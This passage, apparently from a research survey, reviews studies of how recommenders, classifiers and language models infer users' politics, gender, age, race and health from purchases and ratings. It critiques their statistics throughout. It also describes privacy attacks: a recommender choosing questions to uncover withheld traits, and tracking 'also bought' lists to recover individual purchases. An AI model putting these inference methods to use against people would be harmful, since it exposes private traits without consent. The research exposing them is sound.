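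Averaging works badly around hubs, which are nodes with a great many links. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested their network on four datasets, and it beat older methods on two. On the other two, the labelled nodes were connected only through hubs, and two of the three older methods did better than the network on each. The researchers suspect that the fixed averaging is part of the reason. On Amazon, bestsellers and prolific reviewers are hubs. If a jacket connects to a political book only through a novel with thousands of neighbours, very little of the political signal will reach the jacket.

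### Five rounds of training

The first network that Ruch, Decter-Frain and Batra trained had two classes, liberal and conservative, and reached 99.13 per cent accuracy on test data. This was not very surprising, because in the 2017 study the labels of neighbouring books had been enough to classify over 96 per cent of political books. But the network also classified every other product in the graph as liberal or conservative, because the probabilities of the two classes had to add up to 1 even for a non-political product such as a toaster.

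The team therefore checked products by hand, put some in a third, non-political class and retrained the network. By the fifth round, test accuracy was 86.54 per cent. The network classed 8.9 per cent of the unlabelled products as conservative, 2.5 per cent as liberal and 88.6 per cent as non-political.

Accuracy may have fallen because the task got harder, since it is harder to tell a jacket with a political lean from one without than to tell a liberal memoir from a conservative one. Whether 86.54 per cent is impressive depends on the mix of classes in the test data. If that mix matched the network's own output, a program that labelled every product non-political would be right 88.6 per cent of the time.

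The shares of conservative and liberal products are also less certain than they look, because they depend on how confident the network must be before the team accepts a label. Conservative products outnumber liberal ones by more than three to one, although the 2017 coders had found only slightly more conservative books than liberal ones. Conservatives' everyday purchases may be more distinctive, or the network may have reached the confidence threshold more easily for one class than for the other.

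Over the five rounds, openly political products made up less of the network's selections, and products such as climate-change documentaries and gun-rights T-shirts made up more. Ruch, Decter-Frain and Batra interpret this as a sign that the network was learning lifestyle politics. Their examples are weak evidence for that, since a gun-rights T-shirt is itself openly political. People also corrected the network between rounds, so some of the shift must reflect their idea of what counts as political.

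### Which parts of the shop leaned which way

The team also applied the 2017 measures of relevance, alignment and polarisation to Amazon's departments, using a reduced graph that kept only well-connected products and reviewers.

| Group | Relevance | Alignment | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture (books, music, crafts) | 0.0104 | 0.49 | 990 |
| Entertainment | 0.0037 | 0.53 | 237 |
| Electronics, fashion, office | 0.0029 | 0.60 | 150 |
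| Home, garden, food, automotive | 0.0021 | 0.60 | 137 |
| Health, baby, pets | 0.0021 | 0.59 | 110 |

Among 18 narrower categories, automotive products were the most conservative, with an alignment of 0.67, and music was the most liberal, at 0.49.

Only the ranking of these categories is safe to use, because it is uncertain which score counts as neutral. Conservative products had 65 per cent of all political links in this network, and the team didn't rescale alignment to put that average at 0.5. Measured against 0.65, automotive products are about average and the other groups lean liberal. But all five groups score below 0.65, which would be impossible if the scores and the average were based on the same links. The 65 per cent must therefore include links that belong to none of the groups, perhaps those from reviewers.

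To check the measures, the team scored products related to guns and products related to gender. The gender products came out strongly liberal, at 0.25, as expected. Oddly, the gun products scored 0.65, slightly less conservative than car parts.

The paper's main result is that culture was four times as polarised as any other group. Some of this gap comes from size, because larger groups get higher polarisation scores. Culture had three times as many products as entertainment, and a much larger share of its links were political.

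Ruch, Decter-Frain and Batra suggest that categories with few political links but a clear lean might reveal more about customers' politics than books do. The numbers offer limited support for this. Even in the automotive category, a third of the political links went to liberal products, and in the group that contains it, only about one link in 480 was political. One automotive purchase, such as a set of floor mats, is therefore poor evidence of the buyer's politics, though many such purchases together might be better evidence.

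### What the label on a juicer means

The paper lists some ordinary products that the network sorted. On the liberal side are a stainless steel juicer, an organic cotton tote bag, a purple cardigan and a Swarovski dog collar. On the conservative side are barbecue equipment, a Carhartt work jacket, a hunting tripod and a muzzle for a Rottweiler. The team picked these examples because they fit stereotypes, so they don't show how sensible a typical label was. Nobody asked the products' buyers how they vote, whereas the Twitter study could compare its restaurant scores with a survey of customers.

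The label also doesn't separate politics from other traits that buyers share. The graph contained no information on reviewers' age, income, ethnicity or region. The purple cardigan may be on the liberal list because women bought it, and the work jacket may be on the conservative list because of where its buyers lived or what jobs they had.

In *Demographic Confounding Causes Extreme Instances of Lifestyle Politics on Facebook*, Ruch, Zhang and Macy (2022) used Facebook's advertising tools in 2017 to count the liberal and conservative followers of 14,579 interests. They scored each interest from −1 (all liberal) to +1 (all conservative). The most conservative interests were predictable, such as the radio host Rush Limbaugh. The most liberal were Black musicians and actors, including the rapper Dej Loaf at −0.979. Her followers probably didn't follow her for political reasons, but many of them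 belonged to a demographic group that votes heavily for Democrats.

To correct for this, the study compares an interest's followers with other people in the same demographic group:

$$\mu(I)=\sum_i\big[P(C\mid D_i,I)-P(C\mid D_i)\big]\,P(D_i\mid I)$$

In this formula, $P(C\mid D_i,I)$ is the conservative share among followers of interest $I$ who belong to group $D_i$, $P(C\mid D_i)$ is the conservative share of the whole group, and $P(D_i\mid I)$ is the group's share of the followers. Suppose a singer has 900 followers from a group that is 10 per cent conservative and 100 from a group that is 60 per cent conservative, and that each set of followers has the same conservative share as its group. Then 90 + 60 = 150 of the 1,000 followers are conservative, which gives an unadjusted score of −0.7. The adjusted score is 0 because the followers are no more or less conservative than their groups.

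After the adjustment for race and ethnicity, Black artists no longer appeared among the most liberal interests, and the new list included Planned Parenthood and the comedian John Oliver. Adjusting for education, age, gender or income did not have this effect. The study also reports that scores moved sharply towards the centre, but much of that shift comes from a difference between the two formulas. The unadjusted score doubles the distance from an even split and the adjusted formula, as printed, does not, so scores would halve even if demographics made no difference. Planned Parenthood's score went from about −0.95 to −0.44. The change in which interests are at the extremes is better evidence of the adjustment's effect, because halving every score would not change their order.

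Demographics don't fully explain the link between people's interests and their politics. In the Facebook data, groups of interests such as singers kept a political lean after each adjustment, and DellaPosta and colleagues had found the same in survey data. So the network's labels probably reflect politics to some degree, along with age, race, region and other influences on what people buy. Without demographic data on the reviewers, it's impossible to tell how much each contributes.

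### How much the network learned by itself

The Amazon network was trained to tell apart 1,116 books marked as liberal or conservative, so it was given the categories of left and right from the start. Ruch, Decter-Frain and Batra write that it implicitly learned to classify lifestyle politics, much as language models pick up gender stereotypes. That comparison is misleading because language models of the kind they cite learn stereotypes from ordinary text, in which no one has marked words as male or female. The network did have to infer the politics of ordinary products, but people stepped in between rounds to say which ones were not political.

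The network was also a classifier, and it never recommended anything to anyone. A recommender built on the same data would have a different goal, as LightGCN shows. He, Li and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, designed this widely used graph recommender by stripping down earlier ones. It works on a graph of users and items, and a user's embedding in each new layer is a weighted sum of the embeddings of the items that user chose:

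$$e_u^{(k+1)}=\sum_{i\in N_u}\frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_i|}}\,e_i^{(k)}$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of items that user $u$ chose, and $N_i$ is the set of users who chose item $i$. Items get their embeddings from users in the same way. The model omits the matrices and the function $\sigma$ between layers because He and colleagues found that these made recommendations worse. Each final embedding is the average of the embeddings from all the layers, and the predicted score $\hat y_{ui}$ is the dot product of the user's and item's final embeddings.

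The only things LightGCN learns are the starting embeddings, $E^{(0)}$. Training chooses them to minimise

$$-\sum_u\sum_{i\in N_u}\sum_{j\notin N_u}\ln s(\hat y_{ui}-\hat y_{uj})+\lambda\lVert E^{(0)}\rVert^2$$

where $s$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For each user, the formula takes an item the user chose and one the user did not, and it penalises the model unless the chosen item scores clearly higher. Nothing in the formula refers to politics or to any other trait. If a LightGCN model arranged its items from left to right, it would be because doing so helped to predict what people chose, and the word "implicit" would fit.

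There is a plausible route by which this could happen. He and colleagues show that after two layers, the influence of user $v$ on user $u$ is

$$c_{v\to u}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|}\sqrt{|N_v|}}\sum_{i\in N_u\cap N_v}\frac{1}{|N_i|}$$

so sharing an obscure item brings two people closer than sharing a popular one. Take two customers who have each bought ten books and have one in common. If the shared book has 1,000 buyers, the influence is 0.0001. If it is a political tract with five buyers, the influence is 0.02, or 200 times as much. A small political press could thus tie its readers together quite strongly.

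He and colleagues trained LightGCN on Amazon data covering 52,643 users and 91,599 books. On average, its top 20 suggestions contained about 4.1 per cent of the books the team had held back for testing, compared with 3.4 per cent for the more complicated model it was meant to replace. They measured how well it predicted people's choices but did not test whether it had learned politics, which would have required probing the embeddings.

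If someone did find that a graph recommender had learned the politics of products, it might not have learned them from purchases. When Cao and colleagues trained a model called GraphSAGE to predict links in Amazon's co-purchase graph, they also gave it 601 numbers describing each product, 384 of which encoded the words of the title. A model like that could separate liberal from conservative books by their titles alone. LightGCN receives no product descriptions, so it is a better test of whether purchases alone reveal politics.

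The Amazon study's result is therefore more about the data than about any recommender. It shows that the links a recommender would learn from contain enough information to sort political books almost perfectly and ordinary products plausibly. A recommender with enough dimensions could use that information.

### The regression and the filter effect

Ruch, Decter-Frain and Batra also tried to find out where lifestyle politics comes from. People with strong political tastes may carry them from product to product, the platform's links between products may produce it, or some products may appeal to liberal or conservative moral values. To compare these explanations, the team ran a regression to predict each product's political lean, as estimated by the graph neural network. The predictors included how political the product's own links were, how political the reviewer's other reviews were, and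 the moral language in the review, as scored by a language model.

A product's links had the strongest association with its political lean. Their coefficients were 2.75 times as large as the reviewer's for alignment and 3.7 times as large for relevance. Moral language mattered little. The team took this as evidence that network effects among products matter more than the tastes of individual reviewers.

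The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the outcome and the main predictors come from the same graph. The network computed a product's lean from its neighbours, and the regression then found that the lean was related to those neighbours. The way the network works may also explain why product links played a stronger role. A political book linked to a product is one step away, while a political book reviewed by the same person is two steps away. In the toy example, the signal halved between the military history and the jacket, and a similar drop would occur here whatever the real causes were. Schlichtkrull and colleagues guarded against a related problem in their own tests by removing the links used to make the labels.

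The filtering may also have skewed the sample. The team dropped product categories with weaker lifestyle politics and then reviewers with fewer than five reviews, which cut the data from about 1 million rows to 150,000. In the remaining data, sports and outdoor products leaned liberal, although their links to political products leaned conservative. The team attributes this to the cuts removing less active reviewers, and to liberals writing more and longer reviews.

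The paper proposes, but does not test, a "filter effect" in recommenders. If many buyers of an ordinary product also buy a political one, a recommendation engine may learn the connection and start suggesting the political product to other people who look at the ordinary one. Someone shopping for a jacket might see conservative memoirs because previous buyers of the jacket also bought them.

Testing this would require a record of what Amazon showed each shopper and what the shopper then did or, better, an experiment that varied the suggestions. The team had only reviews and product links, but their figures give a rough idea of scale. About one link in 480 for home products is political, so an engine that followed the links in proportion would very rarely show a home shopper a political product. A milder effect, in which the jacket leads to a pistol holster rather than a memoir, could be more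 common, because the network gave a political lean to 11.4 per cent of unlabelled products.

### Newer evidence from purchases

The Amazon data stop in 2014, and more recent studies have mostly used other records and methods. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025) uses newer Amazon data from US consumers, but it predicts attributes such as gender and cigarette use from the categories of products each person bought. *We Are What We Buy* (2025) finds five broad lifestyle patterns in a large set of delivery records. It notes that the card payments used in earlier work showed where people shopped but not what they bought.

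Card payments can nevertheless reveal a good deal about politics. In *Consuming Values*, Conway and Boxell (2026) used a payment card company's transactions, which cover about a fifth of US consumption. They found more than 30 million cardholders whose donations put them on one side of issues such as gun control and gay rights. They trained a model to predict each donor's side from some demographic data and whether the donor had ever bought from each of 1,000 merchants. The model's AUC was 0.91 on donors left out of training.

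Using only the merchants, the model reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.72 using the demographics of a person's home county and 0.55 using those from credit reports. This suggests that purchases are more informative about a person's politics than their address is, though some merchants were useful predictors partly because of where they operate. The best predictors also included media subscriptions and gifts to other organisations with a clear social alignment, so the model's AUC of 0.91 reflects more than lifestyle politics. Like the Amazon network, the model learned from labelled examples, in this case people who cared enough to donate. Its predictions for everyone else were less clear-cut.

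Conway and Boxell also found that a product's political following can change quickly. They studied 116 times a company took a public stand on a divisive issue. After the best-known stands, donors who agreed with the company spent 19 per cent more there over the next month, and donors who disagreed spent 12 per cent less. The gap shrank but was still there a year later. A brand that looked neutral in Amazon's data from 2014 may have a clear political lean now, and a recommender that retrains on recent purchases could pick up the change without anyone at the shop knowing.

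## Predicting gender, age, race and health from ratings and purchases

Calling a zoology book left-leaning or a tripod conservative describes its buyers as a group, but doesn't show whether one customer's traits can be inferred from a shop's records. Until 2024, nobody had published a large set of purchase histories with the buyers' traits attached, so researchers outside companies mostly studied that question with other data, such as film ratings and social media posts.

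### Gender from film ratings

Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012), in *BlurMe*, showed that a recommender could infer a user's gender from ratings alone if a fairly small number of other users had disclosed theirs. They used MovieLens, a public collection of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people. They represented each person as a row of ratings, with a zero for every unrated film, and trained ordinary classifiers to tell men's rows from women's.

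Logistic regression, which gives each film a weight and adds up the evidence, predicted gender correctly 80.2 per cent of the time. That is about eight points better than always answering "man", which would be right 72 per cent of the time because the data include 4,331 men and 1,709 women. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the mix of men and women, was 0.85. *BlurM(or)e* (Strucks, Slokom and Larson, 2019) repeated the experiment and got an accuracy of 76 per cent and an AUC of 0.81. Rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1 raised the accuracy to 81 per cent.

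One of the classifiers that Strucks and colleagues tried used only which films each person had rated, not how many stars they gave. It still predicted gender with an AUC of 0.77, so much of the information about gender was in the choice of films. This matters for shops, which always know what people bought but often don't know whether they liked it.

Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, found 327 studies that predicted demographic traits from digital traces, including 241 on gender and 33 on political orientation. Most of the gender studies used people's writing.

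### A recommender that picks its questions

New users often have to rate a few items before a recommender can suggest anything. Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues pointed out in *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013) that the recommender chooses those items, and could choose them to uncover a trait the user has withheld.

Their method adds one term to matrix factorisation. The rating that user $u$ gives film $i$ is

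$$r_{ui}=q_i\cdot p_u+z_{i,t}+\text{noise}$$

where $q_i$ and $p_u$ are the usual embeddings and $z_{i,t}$ is an adjustment for how users of type $t$, such as women, rate that film. Training on users who have disclosed their type gives the film embeddings and the adjustments. When a new user rates some films, the program computes

$$S=\delta^{\mathsf T}M\,\bar r,\qquad M=I-Q(\lambda I+Q^{\mathsf T}Q)^{-1}Q^{\mathsf T}$$

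and guesses one type if $S$ is positive and the other if it is negative. For each film, $\delta$ holds half the gap between the two types' adjustments, and $\bar r$ holds the user's rating minus the midpoint between them. The rows of $Q$ are the embeddings of the rated films, and $\lambda$ is larger when ratings are noisier.

The matrix $M$ discounts ratings that personal taste could explain. Suppose women's adjustment is one star higher than men's for each of two films, so $\delta$ is 0.5 for both, and a new user rates both films one star above the midpoint. With one-number embeddings and $\lambda=1$, the score is 1/3 if the films appeal to the same taste (embeddings 1 and 1), because the user may simply like that sort of film. If the films appeal to opposite tastes (1 and −1), the score is 1, because no single taste explains both ratings.

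Bhagat and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the questions. The passive method, MaxGap, sorts the films once by the size of the gap between the types and asks everyone about them in that order. The active method chooses each film based on the user's answers so far. For every film not yet rated, it calculates the average chance that the final guess would be wrong, weighting each rating the user might give by its likelihood. It then asks about the film with the lowest average, and repeats this until confidence in the guess is high enough.

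The team tested both methods on three datasets. MovieLens supplied gender and age (18 to 35 or 36 to 65), and Flixster, a larger collection of film ratings, supplied gender. The third dataset held ratings of 50 television shows by 992 Americans who had stated their gender and whether they were Democrats or Republicans. The tests were simulations in which the program could ask only about items that a person had already rated, so every question got an answer. Real users would not have seen many of the films, but a real recommender could choose from its whole catalogue.

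With ten questions, the new methods were 3 to 20 per cent more accurate than the alternatives, depending on the dataset. With 20 films per person, the active method came reasonably close to classifiers that used complete histories. The simple passive method did about as well as the active one for gender on MovieLens and for politics, where a few shows separated the parties.

Complete histories gave these AUCs:

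| | New classifier | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, MovieLens | 0.827 | 0.865 |
| Age, MovieLens | 0.825 | 0.906 |
| Gender, Flixster | 0.650 | 0.861 |
| Gender, television | 0.683 | 0.756 |
| Politics, television | 0.748 | 0.778 |

The new classifier was therefore better only when answers were scarce. The politics result also qualifies a finding that Bhagat and colleagues cite from earlier work, that five television shows immediately reveal a viewer's political views. Even with people's full ratings, when the best classifier compared a random member of one party with a random member of the other, it ranked them in the wrong order more than a fifth of the time.

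The team tested whether the hidden purpose made the recommendations worse by holding back ten ratings per user and predicting them after every ten questions. The active method's errors were close to those from asking about films in random order, so a user could not have detected the attack from bad suggestions. The researchers devised the malicious recommender themselves and do not accuse any company of running one.

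### Purchase histories from Amazon customers

Berke, Calacci and colleagues (2024) published the missing data in *Open e-commerce 1.0, five years of crowdsourced U.S. Amazon purchase histories*. They recruited Amazon customers through two online survey platforms and asked them to download their order histories and answer questions about themselves. Participants were paid even if they refused to share their histories. Of 6,325 respondents, 5,027 shared theirs, which contained 1.85 million purchases from 2018 to 2022. The project stopped in March 2023, when Amazon took down the page that produced the order histories.

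The sample is younger and better educated than the country. Only 3 per cent of participants were 65 or older, compared with 22 per cent of American adults. The survey covered gender, age, race, income, education, sexual orientation and some questions on health, but not politics, so these data can't show whether an Amazon history reveals a customer's political leaning. The best purchase-based evidence on that is still the payment card study, which had an AUC of 0.90 for donors.

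For *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, four of the same researchers kept the 4,248 people who had bought at least 50 different products. They reduced each history to whether the person had ever bought from each of 1,619 product categories. Amazon's categories often omit whether a product is for men or women, so the researchers added a prefix to the category when the product's title contained either word. They also looked up the books' subjects.

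For each trait, they then trained a separate support vector machine on four fifths of the people and tested it on the rest. This type of classifier looks for the boundary that best separates two groups.

| Trait | People with it | AUC, all purchases | AUC, books only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 2,301 | 0.912 | 0.634 |
| Aged 18–34 | 2,084 | 0.808 | 0.660 |
| Aged 35–54 | 1,694 | 0.712 | 0.627 |
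| Aged 55 or older | 470 | 0.868 | 0.619 |
| White | 3,555 | 0.791 | 0.663 |
| Black | 354 | 0.806 | 0.579 |
| Asian | 376 | 0.764 | 0.624 |
| Cigarettes | 600 | 0.728 | 0.575 |
| Marijuana | 892 | 0.634 | 0.550 |
| Alcohol | 1,874 | 0.631 | 0.589 |
| Diabetes | 516 | 0.612 | 0.527 |

Small differences in the table mean little. The team also trained a model to identify men, which is the same task as identifying women because they excluded people who gave another answer. It scored 0.893, about 0.02 away from the model for women, presumably because of a different split of people into training and test groups. The researchers conclude that Black customers are easier to identify than white ones, but those two scores differ by even less.

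The middle age group was probably hardest to pick out because its shopping overlaps with that of both the younger and the older group.

The health and substance scores are low partly because the survey asked about the participant, anyone in their household, and anyone who shared their Amazon account. A healthy participant who lives with a father who has diabetes counts as a "yes", even if the father shops elsewhere.

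To reduce this problem, the team separately analyzed people who lived alone and didn't share their account. The AUC for gender rose to about 0.97, and the AUC for diabetes rose from 0.612 to 0.819, which is the basis for the paper's headline claim of an AUC above 0.8. That claim is shaky because only 61 people in this group had diabetes and a fifth of the participants were used for testing, so the score depends on about 12 people with diabetes. With so few, the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.97. If shared households had been the main obstacle, marijuana use should also have become easier to predict among people living alone, but its AUC fell to 0.589.

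### More categories, better guesses

The researchers call their results lower bounds because Amazon has more customers, more detailed data and better models than they did. They checked part of this argument by giving the classifier random subsets of the categories.

| Share of categories | Female | Aged 55 or older | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
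| 50% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

About 16 categories were enough to predict gender somewhat, and the gender score had nearly levelled off with half the categories included. The scores for diabetes, race and the oldest age group were still rising when all the categories were included, so a company that sells a wider range of goods could probably predict these attributes better. The experiment varied the range of products but not the number of customers, so it doesn't show how much a company gains from learning from millions of people.

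The team also added products in roughly the order in which Amazon moved into new businesses. The AUC for identifying women was 0.634 with books alone, 0.779 after adding shoes and socks, and 0.817 after then adding Whole Foods groceries. Footwear added only 18 categories, but shoes often have "men" or "women" in the title. Footwear helped much less with age. The AUC rose from 0.660 to 0.676 for the youngest group and from 0.627 to 0.666 for the middle one, but fell from 0.619 to 0.587 for the oldest, which can happen when extra data mostly adds noise to a small model.

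### Which products gave people away

To see which categories mattered, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the same data. It was somewhat less accurate, with an AUC of 0.852 for identifying women, but it gives an odds ratio for each category. The odds ratio is the factor by which a purchase in that category multiplies the odds of having the trait when all other purchases stay the same.

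Rolling papers had an odds ratio of 34 for marijuana use. The odds ratios for cigarette use were 18 for ashtrays and 13 for cigarette cases, and containers for used needles had an odds ratio of 7.5 for diabetes. If someone's other purchases suggested a 12 per cent chance of diabetes in the household, buying a needle container would raise that estimate to about 51 per cent. A person could draw these conclusions without machine learning, though a customer may not think about them when ordering.

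Predictions of gender, age and race relied more on many weak signals. Hair extensions (9.1) and women's wigs (5.4) pointed to Black customers, pickles (5.6) and trampolines (4.4) to white customers, and prescription glasses (5.1) to people over 55.

Some of the ratios are hard to believe. Shower caps (8.5) were a stronger sign of diabetes than needle containers, and animal muzzles (6.8) came close behind. Women's nail polish was among the ten strongest signs that a customer was a man. The model estimated 1,619 ratios from about 3,400 people, and only around 50 people had bought from some of the categories, so any list of the most extreme ratios will include flukes. The classifier can still work well, because errors in individual ratios partly cancel out when it adds up a whole history. But a list of revealing products is much less reliable than the overall AUC, and shoppers don't protect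 themselves by avoiding a product on it, such as pickles.

### What a high AUC means for one customer

An AUC of 0.819 doesn't mean that a customer flagged by the classifier has an 82 per cent chance of having diabetes. The chance is usually much lower, because it also depends on how common diabetes is. If a share $\pi$ of customers have a trait, and a cutoff flags a share $t$ of those who have it and a share $f$ of those who don't, then the share of flagged customers who really have it is

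$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Calculating $t$ and $f$ from an AUC requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If they follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, then at an AUC of 0.819, a cutoff that flags half of the people with diabetes also flags about 10 per cent of everyone else.

Of the Amazon customers who lived and shopped alone, 6.8 per cent had diabetes. In 1,000 such people, the cutoff would correctly flag 34 of the 68 with diabetes and wrongly flag about 92 of the other 932, so a flagged customer would have a 27 per cent chance of having diabetes. For a trait that affects one person in 100, the same classifier would flag 5 people correctly and 98 wrongly, and that chance would fall to 5 per cent.

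A stricter cutoff gives more reliable guesses about fewer people. If the cutoff caught only one in ten people with diabetes, about 59 per cent of those flagged would have it. In the full sample, where the AUC is 0.612, a cutoff that caught half of the "yes" households would be right about only 17 per cent or so of the customers it flagged, compared with 12 per cent for customers picked at random.

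Gender is much easier to predict because the two groups are about the same size. Under the same assumption, an AUC of 0.912 corresponds to guessing gender correctly about 83 per cent of the time.

Whether 27 per cent is good enough depends on the use. An advertiser selling glucose monitors would reach four times as many people with diabetes per advertisement as it would by picking customers at random, and would lose little on the wrong guesses. An insurer or employer making a decision about one person could not defend being wrong nearly three times in four. Customers may object to either use, and it is unclear whether European law treats such a guess as health data.

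### What a store's recommender may have learned

Every classifier so far was trained on data from people who had already stated their gender, age or health. Their success shows that someone with enough labeled examples can infer these traits from ratings or purchases, but not that Amazon's recommender has done so. The Amazon study was done without access to the company's models, and it says it has no evidence that Amazon uses purchases to target medical services. It suggests that traits like these may be hidden variables in the models that deliver advertisements, which is plausible, but it did not test this.

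The results suggest which traits a recommender is likely to learn. Gender affects purchases in so many categories that a small random sample of them reveals it, so a model that learns something like gender can improve many of its predictions. The Spotify recommender described earlier learned it from listening habits. Only a few products strongly indicate diabetes, and most customers never buy them, so a model would gain little from giving diabetes a separate direction. The model might still link needle containers to glucose tablets, and that could be enough for it to recommend diabetes products to a customer without representing diabetes as a trait of theirs.

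### Language models guess from stereotypes

A language model can guess a shopper's gender without training on anyone's purchase history, because it has learned from text what people associate with men and women. In *The LLM Wears Prada*, Luca, Beneduce and colleagues (2025) tested this on 3,449 people from the same Amazon dataset who did not share their accounts. The abstract mentions six models, but the results cover five: Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, QwQ, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced them.

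The researchers gave each model a person's purchases and asked it to predict the buyer's gender and briefly explain. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of people labelled as a given gender who were that gender with the share of that gender's members the model identified. The scores ranged from 0.666 to 0.698, but they are hard to judge because the paper doesn't specify whether F1 was calculated for one gender or averaged over both. If it was calculated for women, who made up 51.6 per cent of the sample, a program that always answered "female" would score 0.68.

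The explanations relied heavily on stereotypes. Gemma misclassified one man as a woman because of his hair extensions, tooth whitener, moisturiser and sexual wellness products, although men in the dataset often bought such things. It misclassified another man partly because he had bought many books, which it described as "likely books with themes appealing to women", although it had labelled books gender-neutral in the first man's case. Its input apparently did not include titles, since its explanations refer to Amazon's category labels.

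An explanation of this kind is also generated text, so it may not describe what produced the answer. Luca and colleagues therefore also checked which product categories were associated with each predicted gender. The categories most strongly associated with Gemma predicting a man were computer hardware, other electronics and steering wheels. Those associated with it predicting a woman included bras and skin serum, but also cooktops, bathtubs and dinnerware.

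The team compared these associations with what men and women had bought. Both the models and the purchase data linked bras to women. All five models associated DVD players and accessories for off-road vehicles with men, but women were more likely to have bought them. The models associated medical supplies with women, but men were more likely to have bought them. Some of the surprising patterns in the purchase data may be due to chance, since the comparison included categories with as few as 33 entries. Overall, the categories the models linked to each gender overlapped more with real purchases for men than for women.

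The researchers then repeated the test, asking the models to avoid bias and stereotypes. F1 fell by less than 0.01 on average, and the models declined to answer in 2 to 7 per cent of cases. The explanations became more cautious, but a model that is still asked for a gender has little besides stereotypes to base its answer on. For one man, Gemma changed its answer from female to male, citing his trousers and electronic cables.

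Unlike a classifier trained on purchases, a language model can guess customers' gender without the shop first knowing the gender of any of them. But its guesses come from what people write about men and women, and they will be worst for customers who don't shop as expected. The classifier could learn patterns that contradict those expectations, such as women buying DVD players.

### Working out one purchase from public lists

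A recommender's public output can also expose individual purchases, even when the store keeps every history secret. In 2011, Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues showed in *You Might Also Like* how to infer these purchases from changes in "also bought" lists.

The attacker starts with items the target is known to have bought, perhaps because the target reviewed them. When the target buys something new, that item becomes slightly more similar to everything in their history. The attacker checks the similar-item lists for the known items every day. If the same new item appears or rises in many of them at once, the attacker concludes that the target bought it.

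This works best with obscure items. If two books have 20 buyers each and none in common, the first shared buyer raises their cosine similarity from 0 to about 0.05, which could easily put them on each other's lists. If two bestsellers have 10,000 buyers each and 100 in common, another shared buyer raises it only from 0.0100 to 0.0101. A combination of obscure items also helps to identify the buyer, since few other customers will own all of them. A political tract from a small press would therefore expose its buyer more than a senator's bestselling memoir would.

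Calandrino and colleagues tried this on LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books. They followed three very active users for four months, starting with 200 known books for each. The program made 58 inferences per user with 50 per cent accuracy, or 6 with 90 per cent accuracy when they set it to be more cautious. Many mistakes came from public libraries that had accounts on the site, because their huge collections contained all the targeted user's books.

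For a larger test, they built a recommender much like Amazon's and ran it on film-rating histories from 10,000 Netflix customers. They assumed half of each person's history was public, and targeted people with at least 100 public entries. Over one month, the program identified 4.5 per cent of those people's new entries with 90 per cent accuracy, or 7.5 per cent with 80 per cent accuracy. Most of the films it identified were not obvious guesses, as the typical one would have ranked below the top 1,000 in a recommender's predictions for that person.

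The evidence from Amazon itself is weaker. The team followed several hundred active reviewers for a month, and the program made 290,182 inferences, but only 787 had support from at least five lists. The team had no purchase records, so they could confirm an inference only if the customer later reviewed the item. They describe three selected successes, which show that the method can work on Amazon but not how often it does. In one, a customer had reviewed many gay-themed books and films. Within a day, another gay-themed film entered the lists of five items he had reviewed, and its sales rank jumped at about the same time. The program inferred that he had bought the film, and he reviewed it within a month.

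Unlike the classifiers, which estimate traits, these attacks recover actual purchases. But an attacker who finds that a customer bought a needle container or a party manifesto also learns something about that customer's health or politics, without a classifier. Amazon has since given much of the space for "also bought" lists to sponsored products, so an attacker there would have less to watch.

The 2011 method also reveals only what people buy after observation begins. In *Exposing Private User Behaviors of Collaborative Filtering via Model Inversion Techniques*, Hidano, Murakami and colleagues (2020) showed in simulations that an attacker can uncover earlier behaviour too by adding fake users to a recommender and seeing some of its suggestions to the target.

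## The left-right axis in X's recommender

The most direct evidence about what a deployed recommender has learned comes from the social network X, formerly Twitter. The Amazon evidence is less direct because outsiders saw only the output of the recommender behind the "also bought" lists, and the graph neural network that researchers could fully inspect sorted Amazon's products but never recommended anything. X's recommender learns from the accounts users follow and the web pages they share, which is the same kind of data as a shop's records of which customers bought which products. The company has also published a good deal about how the recommender works, so researchers know roughly what to look for.

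Two French studies from 2026 make up for each other's weaknesses. In one, the researchers trained a small recommender themselves, so they could examine every number in it. In the other, they worked backwards from suggestions X had actually shown people.

### A recommender trained on shared links

Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026), in *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, call their experiment semi-synthetic because the data came from real users but the recommender was their own. They randomly drew 40,000 people from 361,831 French Twitter users who followed enough politicians for researchers to estimate their politics. They collected up to 3,200 recent posts from each person and kept those that linked to another website, which left 23.5 million posts linking to 426,014 websites.

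They put these into a user-item table with a row for each user and a column for each website. Each cell held the number of times that user had shared that site. The table had no column for politics, age or gender, so any left-right pattern was present only in who shared which sites.

Next, they compressed the table with a form of matrix factorisation that requires every number in the embeddings to be zero or more. They tried embeddings of different lengths, and twelve numbers best predicted shares the model had not seen. For a typical user, about 35 per cent of the model's top ten suggestions were sites the person had shared, compared with about one in 10,000 for random guesses. Because twelve numbers had to replace 426,014 columns, the model could keep only patterns that helped to predict a great many shares.

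The team then compared each of the twelve dimensions with political scores from outside the table. Earlier work had estimated these scores from the politicians each user followed, on a scale where 0 is the far left and 10 the far right. For each dimension $j$ and each position $\phi$ on the scale, the team calculated

$$S_j(\phi)=\frac{E[L_j\mid\Phi=\phi]-E[L_j]}{\sigma_j}$$

where $L_j$ is a user's value on the dimension, $\Phi$ is the user's political position and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of $L_j$. If far-left users average two standard deviations above the overall mean, the result at that end of the scale is 2. Ignoring the sign and averaging over the whole scale gives what the team calls the global attribution factor. Every part of the scale counts equally in this average, however few users it holds.

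Two dimensions stood out, one with high values for left-wing users and a global factor of 0.94, and the other with high values for right-wing users and a factor of 0.59. Users with the highest values on either dimension also tended to be hostile to elites, because the far left and the far right in France both are. A third dimension distinguished users with unusually little hostility to elites.

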